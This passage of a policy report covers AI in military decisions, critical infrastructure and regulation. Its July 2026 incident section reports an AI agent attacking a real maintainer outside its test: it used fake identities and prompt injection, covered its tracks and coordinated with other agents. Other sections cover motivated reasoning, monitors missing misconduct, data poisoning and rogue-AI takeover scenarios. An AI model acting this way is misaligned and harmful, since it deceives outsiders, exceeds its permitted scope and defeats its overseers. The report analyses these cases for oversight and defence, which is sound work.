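Payne gave each AI player a role as well as a situation. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini sometimes echoed that description when it claimed to be using unpredictability as a tool. Some of what looks like the model's temperament may therefore be the result of following its assigned role. The same problem would arise in a headquarters, however, since staff also tell a model what role to play, and an instruction to "think like a bold commander" could change its advice without anyone noticing.

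Jensen and colleagues cite two other studies in which language or wording also affected models' decisions. In one, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. In the other, rewording a military crisis, or simply running it again, changed the decisions.

People also escalate in war games. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon game whose players included senior officials, limited nuclear strikes grew into an all-out exchange. Many human players also attacked nuclear command networks in the games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite. Payne's models played only each other, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so neither study can show that a model is more aggressive than the officials it would advise.

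Both studies also tested models that now have successors. OpenAI alone has released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra since GPT-5.2. The newer models might be more restrained, but that isn't a safe assumption, because OpenAI's models got worse from one version to the next in the British government's tests of a different kind of misconduct.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models' hacking ability by asking them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran one such exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. They left internet access on so the models could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July the security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

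Claude Mythos 5 looked for a way into the simulated network through a real open-source project, whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. It submitted malicious code, invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, and sent messages meant to trick the maintainer's AI coding tools into running harmful instructions. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

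The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Staff counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test conditions explain part of this. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. But in others the agent went outside the exercise even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed to a simpler failure in several AI companies' tests. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

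### What the replays found

One explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. AISI's researchers tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task regularly replaces its working history with a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information, such as statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the attack.

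After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. For three of the five, this gap between answers and actions was slight or absent when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

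Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers keep. Sometimes it argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found were for continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they had no access to the training data.

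The researchers then built 100 other simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1 per cent or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The low figures may overstate how safe the models are. When GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason it wrote down was a practical obstacle, so it might attack if that obstacle disappeared. The newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether those models have become safer or only better at spotting tests. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the responses from its tools were fake.

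### Anthropic's reply and METR's review

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* on 23 October, the same day as AISI's findings. Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, and noted that the safeguards on its generally available models had been off. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the newer models' behaviour.

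Anthropic had already examined four other cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a hacking test after being told, wrongly, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. One of the four also involved Mythos 5. The false information made these break-ins more excusable than Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test, where it concluded by itself that the maintainer was simulated. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, which suggests that such incidents are rare in Anthropic's own testing, at least among those a scan can recognise.

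The incidents bear on Anthropic's broader claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Material missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

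When the risk of global catastrophe is low because a model's ability is limited, it stays low only until the next big improvement. A low risk of catastrophe is also weak evidence about harm confined to a single asset, which requires far less ability.

### What follows for advisers and agents

A model that only recommends can still be useful if staff treat its answer as one sample from a range of possible answers. They could run each question several times, vary the wording and the order of the options, and show the commander how the answers were spread. They should also include concessions, delay and a call to the other side among the options. This is easy in peacetime planning, when staff have time for extra runs. In the last ten minutes before missiles land, five conflicting recommendations would reflect the model's uncertainty better than one, but they would hardly be more useful to the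 commander. This is another reason to keep models from giving fresh advice on escalation at that point.

A system that is allowed to act needs stricter limits, because the replays cast doubt on two common safeguards. The first is interviewing the model before deployment. Mythos 5 correctly said that attacking outsiders is wrong, but attacked anyway. The second is having another model check the agent's reasoning for bad intentions. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the agent's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Limits on what the agent can reach do not depend on its reasoning, so AISI has decided that its staff must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

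Armed forces have a particular reason to worry about agents that mistake real people for simulated ones, because they regularly hold exercises on the equipment they would use in war. An agent on a military network would therefore see plenty of genuine evidence that an event might be a drill. Some models state that they are in a simulation even during ordinary work, which OpenAI found in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. An agent that made the same mistake about a live weapons network might take an action it would have called harmful if asked.

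The decisive test of AI models as advisers would measure what officers do with the advice. Researchers could give several hundred officers the same crisis and randomly assign them to work alone, with one answer from a model, or with a range of its answers. If 20 per cent of officers working alone chose a nuclear threat, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 30 per cent among those given advice. The officers working alone would also provide the human baseline that both nuclear studies lack.

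Testing an agent would require a copy of the real system, a difficult task, and a forbidden shortcut that looks easy and useful. The agent must also be unable to tell the test from ordinary work, which is getting harder to achieve with each generation of models. A single attack would be enough reason to deny the agent authority to act alone, but a test with no attacks would be weaker evidence that it is safe. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs, but even if it had not suspected a test, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that encountered such a shortcut 1,000 times a year would attack about ten times.

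## Whether protected assets could be taken over and how a state would recover them

An AI agent that attacks strangers, as Mythos 5 did in July 2026, would find a missile force much harder to take over than a small town's waterworks, mainly because an outsider can reach fewer of its controls over a network. AI has recently become good enough at hacking to threaten weakly defended assets, whether it acts on its own or under the direction of a hostile state or criminal group. How much harm a takeover does depends on whether staff can run the asset without its computers, and hardly anyone has published measurements of that.

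### Why some assets are harder to reach

An intruder who got into the closed networks that serve American land-based missiles would still have to deceive or bypass the two officers who turn the keys.

Isolating a system from the internet gives it only limited protection. Around 2010, the Stuxnet sabotage software wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, although the control network there had no internet connection. Somebody probably carried the software in on a portable device. Conventional weapons have also done badly in tests. In 2018, Congress's auditors reported that Pentagon testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they examined during development. In one case, two testers gained access within an hour and full control within a day.

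Water and power companies often allow remote access because sending staff to every pumping station is expensive. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station that served the area around Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. An alarm alerted the staff, who switched to running the station by hand. Many old controllers are vulnerable because they execute any command that reaches them, and engineers can update them only when the plant stops. But older plants also tend to have mechanical safety devices that software cannot override, such as a bolt that springs out and shuts off the steam when a turbine spins too fast.

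Even careful owners are exposed to attacks through suppliers they share with others. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. One was the agency that maintains America's nuclear warheads, although the Energy Department, which oversees the agency, said it had found the code only on business networks.

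| Asset | What makes it hard to take over | What exposes it | How people could manage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | Closed networks, keys, launch crews | Suppliers; data shared with conventional forces | Other command posts, aircraft and radio links |
| Conventional command | Secret networks; people operate most equipment | Software that many headquarters share | Radio, paper maps and staff who can still plan by hand |
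| Power and water | Mechanical safety devices, local hand controls | Remote access, old controllers | Crews who drive to each site |
| State money and administration | Second approvals, records at other banks | Staff accounts, public websites | Paper forms; recalling payments if someone notices quickly |
| Data centres and AI models | Guards, tightly held accounts | Thousands of users; models that thieves can copy | Cutting the power, though nobody can recall a stolen copy |

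The risk of a takeover also depends on who the attacker is. A hostile state can spend years on one target and recruit an insider, but it risks retaliation. Criminals usually want money and settle for easier targets, though they can still do great harm. In 2021 a gang attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast for several days as a precaution. An AI system that already had authority over the asset would not need to break in to take it over.

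### What an AI system inside the asset adds

An AI assistant can connect systems that engineers deliberately kept apart. Thapa and colleagues warn in their August 2026 review of critical infrastructure that these software links can bypass physical isolation. In their scenario of the misled grid assistant, a false document could influence a switch that no office computer can reach.

An attacker could corrupt an assistant by slipping examples into its training data that give it a hidden trigger, like the date in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. In October 2025, after work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, AISI reported that such poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. About 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Staff would notice gibberish, but they would be much less likely to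 notice a demand forecast that was wrong only on the coldest night of the year.

Attackers can also hide instructions in the material an AI assistant reads as it works. A language model receives its commands and this material as one stream of text and can confuse the two, so it may follow a sentence hidden in a supplier's manual as if it were a command.

How much damage that sentence does depends on the assistant's permissions. An assistant that reads repair tickets and can only draft work orders would send an engineer an odd draft, but one that can also change the protection settings at 200 substations could alter all of them before anyone looked. Thapa and colleagues therefore recommend "bounded deployment", with narrow permissions, human approval for important steps and a way to undo changes. They also point out that tools for listing the models, data and software libraries inside an AI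 product are still immature. As a result, two utilities may depend on the same model without knowing it, and a flaw in that model would affect both.

The evidence is much better for some of these dangers than for others. Thapa and colleagues kept 226 sources after screening, and a source could count towards more than one topic. They used 157 for new abilities to attack and defend but only 23 for failures that spread from one system to another. A blackout that spreads through a shared AI model is plausible, but people still mostly infer the risk from how the systems connect.

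### How good AI has become at hacking

AISI has tested whether models can attack an industrial control system in a simulation called Cooling Tower. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could not finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the result was weak evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version of the same model became the first to complete the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

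With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulation was also easier than a real attack, because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms had no consequences. The test therefore shows that AI can take over a poorly guarded control system once it is inside, but not that it could do the same to a power station whose staff were watching for an attack.

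But AI models' hacking ability is improving quickly. AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long an expert would need to do them. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded even that trend.

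Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of the second skill, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline, but the companies that used the model had also received up to $100 million in credits to fund the search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

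Faster attacks on known flaws especially threaten strategic assets because their owners are slow to fix flaws. If a plant updates its controllers only during a yearly shutdown, a newly published flaw stays open for six months on average. Restricting access to the best models gives such owners only a little more time. AISI found in 2026 that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A criminal gang may therefore be able to use an open model to build an attack before the plant's next shutdown, even if only a restricted model can build it today.

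Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and at first let only trusted testers use its strongest abilities. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare and that hospitals and water treatment plants would be among the targets. Some of the signatories sell the defences they recommend, but their warning fits the test results.

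At least one well-equipped company has already suffered such an attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Breaking the mathematics behind cryptography could expose many assets at once. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets machines check who sent them. A substation controller, for example, might accept a software update only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. An attacker who could forge that signature could install malicious software without finding a flaw in the controller.

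In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

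On 2 December, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026)). Both assessments can be true if an attack is difficult today but will get easier.

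Neither company has named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which assets are exposed. The July results in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) are easier to judge. Mythos Preview helped weaken a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but neither result affected systems in use. Whatever the December findings turn out to be, old equipment will be the hardest to protect, because a controller with its cryptography fixed in hardware has to be replaced, and a large utility may have thousands of them. A web company can switch to a new standard with a software update.

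### What officials lacked in RAND's exercises

If prevention failed, a government would first have to work out what had happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research organisation RAND rehearsed this four times in 2025, using a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Current and former American officials took 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere took the rest. Participants played the president's senior security advisers in two-hour sessions.

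The players first learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories for no known reason, and they did not communicate.

Players who suspected China saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent an attack on Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks. A government can hardly do both, so every group wanted a faster way to identify an attacker. They also found some steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

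Players also did not know which machines they could shut down separately, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or how to reach the companies that owned it. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a prepared channel to Beijing. One group realised that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks players needed to organise any of this. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that citizens would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

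These exercises are useful mainly for identifying what to prepare. The organisers decided in advance that the AI would spread across the world, so the outcome isn't evidence that an AI could do so. No one had to carry out any decisions either, so the exercises didn't test whether the tools players asked for would have worked.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also published by RAND, found similar gaps in real institutions. Governments and companies have no shared definition of loss of control and no agreed threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring. Somani and colleagues want governments to consider making incident reports compulsory, and developers to write clear procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly.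 OpenAI's slow reaction in July suggests that regular practice matters as much as written procedures.

### Drastic ways to stop a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could carry out alone and quickly if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened the survival of humanity or the U.S. government.

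| Option | What it would take | Main cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland United States strongly | Ruined power grids, and possible retaliation by states that mistake it for a first strike | Buildings shield computers, and nobody can test the effect beforehand |
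| Shutting down the internet | Control of most of the world's largest network companies, or of all 12 organisations that run its central address directory | Payments, emergency services and the people fighting the AI would lose their connections too | The AI might find other routes, and existing copies would survive |
| Releasing AI programs that delete the rogue AI or use up its computing power | Technology that nobody has developed | The new programs might also escape control | Nobody knows how they would do against a more capable system |

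Nine of the 12 organisations that run the directory are American, which makes that route the most practical way to disrupt the internet. But many computers keep copies of the directory, so most address lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI could store the addresses it needed. Physically disconnecting the network would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables in operation or planned. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments need to plan together before a crisis.

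He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and these would matter far more if an AI had taken over only one asset. A government that knows where the AI is running can isolate that building with a tiny fraction of the harm that broader measures would cause. Speed matters a great deal because local measures become less useful with each additional place the AI reaches.

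*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases the response on whether an AI system is actively resisting. If several systems have merely triggered one another, automatic circuit breakers could stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices plunge. If an AI is resisting, officials would escalate step by step and remove it completely before restoring power or connections, since it might have left dormant copies that would restart the problem.

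Gruetzemacher also argues that officials will hesitate to shut anything down if they expect the shutdown to kill people. Backup power and stocks of food and medicine would make that decision easier. He thinks such preparations might also deter an AI from attempting a takeover. That is speculative, but the supplies would help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack too, so they are worth having even if he is wrong.

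### Restoring power by hand

The attack on Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015 is the best-known case of people recovering an asset without its computers. Hackers, whom the United States later identified as Russian military officers, opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations of three regional power companies. Roughly 225,000 customers lost electricity. Some operators watched the hackers move their cursors and could not regain control. The hackers also wiped computers and disabled the equipment that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not switch the power back on from the control room.

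Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Repairing the control systems took much longer, and the companies were still operating some equipment manually more than two months later.

This worked because the breakers had hand controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. The crews also had vehicles and a way to coordinate. The power stations were unharmed, and the hackers had opened switches without destroying transformers, which can take more than a year to replace.

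A larger attack would have been much harder to reverse. If 15 crews each need an hour to reach and restart a substation, they can restore 30 substations in two hours, but 300 would take them 20 hours. The batteries that run a substation's switches and protective relays often last only about eight hours, so later crews would find more equipment without power. After the blackout of April 2025, Spain took until the next morning to restore nearly all its supply, even though its engineers had working control systems and help from France and Morocco.

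Grids are also getting harder to run by hand, because engineers can't telephone a million rooftop solar panels and home batteries the way they can a few dozen power stations. If a grid company relies on software to balance all of these and lets its older methods lapse, its crews may be able to close every breaker and still be unable to keep the supply stable.

Removing a fault does not repair the damage it has already done. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A state that switched off a misbehaving AI model within an hour might likewise spend weeks undoing the model's changes to benefit records or supply orders.

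### Drills that would measure recovery

In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the United States and four close allies told company boards that "it is not enough to have controls", because leaders must be confident that the controls will work in a real incident (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). Leaders can gain that confidence only by testing the controls in a drill.

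The most useful measurement compares how long recovery takes with how long people can wait. Suppose a town's water tanks last 24 hours. If staff need six hours to notice an attack and another ten to start the pumps by hand, they have eight hours to spare. If an attack on several towns at once doubles the time needed to start the pumps to 20 hours, the tanks run dry two hours before the pumps start. A utility could measure these times by running one district without its control network for a day, starting at a time that only the safety officer knows.

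Backups need a similar test. If an intruder was in the system for 200 days and the owner keeps backups for 90, every copy may contain the intruder's changes. Staff should regularly rebuild a control system on empty machines from an older, clean copy kept offline, and record how long it takes. They should also time how long it takes to find and cancel every permission an AI agent holds, then check whether the work continues without the agent.

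Recovery drills can also include live attackers. In 2018 DARPA had researchers and utility crews restart a blacked-out test grid on Plum Island, near New York, while a team of hackers kept attacking it. An updated version could give the hackers current AI models and compare crews who rely on AI assistants with crews who work without them. AISI already plans to add active defenders to its simulations, which would help show how much the success at Cooling Tower depended on the absence of defenders.

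RAND could test players' decisions in the same way. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a way to identify the attacker quickly. By giving it to only half the groups, the organisers could see whether those groups were less likely to prepare for war with the wrong opponent. With four groups, a clear result would be mostly luck, but each session lasts only two hours, so running 40 would take little effort compared with the harm one wrong decision could cause.

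## Whether domestic rules can keep people in control

Recovery drills are expensive and can embarrass the people in charge, so few organisations will hold them regularly unless they have to. The same is true of keeping records, testing software and preserving a way to work by hand. Some American and European rules now require parts of this. They are strictest for machines that fire weapons or protect equipment, and much looser for software that advises the person making the decision.

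### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the main American policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

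That phrase allows more than it seems to. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence act, cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that nobody has to control the weapon by hand, as long as a person assesses the surroundings and decides to use it. The weapon can then act alone. An officer could, for example, send a drone to patrol a 20-kilometre square for two hours and attack any air defence radar it finds. The officer has judged the place, the time and the kind of target, but if the enemy parks a radar beside a hospital an hour later, that judgement is out of date. The directive reduces this danger by requiring clear procedures for switching functions off and clear signals about what the system is doing, but these help only if someone is watching and still in contact with the drone.

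Senior officials in the Defense Department, which is also the department that wants the weapons, enforce the directive through two reviews. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development. For the second review, before deployment, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

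Congress has added some outside scrutiny. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, notify them in writing within 30 days of each waiver, and report to them yearly until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the directive covers. Basumallik and colleagues point out that nobody has to tell the committees if a waiver runs past its expected end date. The public learns much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) could not establish whether the Pentagon had reviewed any weapon, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the Pentagon hardly more open nearly three years later.

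On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast. But the best reason to put the directive's main requirements into law is that the Secretary of Defense can rewrite it in 90 days, which makes it a weak limit on his power.

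Lawmakers would then have to settle what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Small changes in wording can affect which weapons a law covers. One U.S. Senate bill covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets without further human intervention, while another bill in Congress covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Under the second wording, an armed drone that finds targets by itself but waits for permission to fire might count as autonomous.

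### Nuclear launch and the 2027 defence bill

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checking messages from commanders and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy protects the step at which two officers turn their keys. It does little about how the president reached the decision, and as a statement of policy it carries no penalty.

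The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more in June 2026, in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that:

- operators can supervise a system, intervene, end its action and take manual control;
- the system gives them adequate monitoring data and keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
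- the Pentagon's operational testers check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts;
- a central repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- AI never makes the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly contributed language on human responsibility for lethal force to a defense bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted the framework, and the same draft bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

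The record-keeping rule may be the most useful of these. If Maven had to keep such records, investigators with access to them could find out what part the software played in the strike on the school in Minab. The launch ban would outlaw only the automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's dead hand, which Strategic Command has not asked for. It would still allow the manual mode, in which software recommends a response. The draft also leaves open whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive the reviews.

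The House took a lighter approach. Its version would require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and include procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and stop each use of force. The House Armed Services Committee placed this next to a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, in an announcement that did not mention AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on deputy directors for the operational test office and access to its annual reports. That section could help the testers, but it would not replace the launch ban or the record-keeping rule. The June draft is not binding, and whether negotiators kept those two provisions, and in what words, matters more than the length of the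 AI provisions.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to go further than the committee with the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which she introduced on 2 June. The Arms Control Association describes the bill as a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which the committee left out of its draft. The bill would also set up an approval process for "high-consequence" uses of AI, including the selection of nuclear targets, support for lethal targeting and cyber operations that affect outside systems. An under secretary or an official of at least equal rank would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, documented its limits, prepared a fallback and arranged to keep logs.

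### Power, water and the EU AI Act

As written, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is stricter than any rule American utilities face. It classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer must assess the risks, test the system, build in automatic logging and make sure a person can override or stop it. The developer must also enable the people overseeing the system to recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, known as automation bias. The company that uses the system must assign trained staff to oversee it and must keep the logs for at least six months. National regulators can fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

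The term "safety component" is narrow, however. The Act's preamble describes it as a part that protects people or equipment but is not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as a water pressure monitor. Software used only for cybersecurity does not count. An AI system that balances supply and demand across a grid could therefore fall outside the category because the grid cannot run without it. Developers of infrastructure systems also generally certify their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

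The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them for infrastructure to 2 December 2027. The original Act also exempts most systems already in use when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Public authorities get extra time but must eventually bring these systems into compliance. A private utility that installs an AI assistant in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the new requirements.

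The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the same model advises a grid operator and an air force, the Act covers only the grid operator's use.

American, Australian and partner cybersecurity agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025. They advised owners to consider whether they need AI, require suppliers to disclose AI in their products, and send data out of the control network without giving the AI a way back in. They also advised operators to keep their manual skills and warned against letting language models make safety decisions. An owner who followed this guidance would be much better protected against the misled grid assistant that Thapa and colleagues imagined, but the guidance is voluntary.

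In the United States, large power companies face mandatory reliability standards, with fines for breaking them, but the small waterworks that are easiest to attack are among the assets with the weakest rules. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. It withdrew the instruction that October after several states and industry groups challenged it in court.

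### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks for ways in which a country's nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants these reviews to be comprehensive, independent and periodic, and to cover related systems as well as the weapons.

There is some evidence that domestic rules work. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up an independent review under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Partly as a result, by 1997 the Navy had changed its submarines so that a crew needed a code from outside to fire its missiles. Until then, the main protection against a rogue crew was that many people aboard had to cooperate to launch. Congress ordered another independent review in the defence act for fiscal 2022.

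According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the systems. Reviewers cannot assess a language model by inspecting its design, as they can with a lock that does the same thing every time, because nobody specified in advance how the model should respond to each report. They would have to trace where its output goes, including from conventional intelligence systems into nuclear briefings, and then watch what officers do with it.

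Thirty years between reviews is also far too long for software that suppliers may replace every few months. A full review of the whole force about every five years could be enough, if any change to a model used in warning or planning triggered a smaller review.

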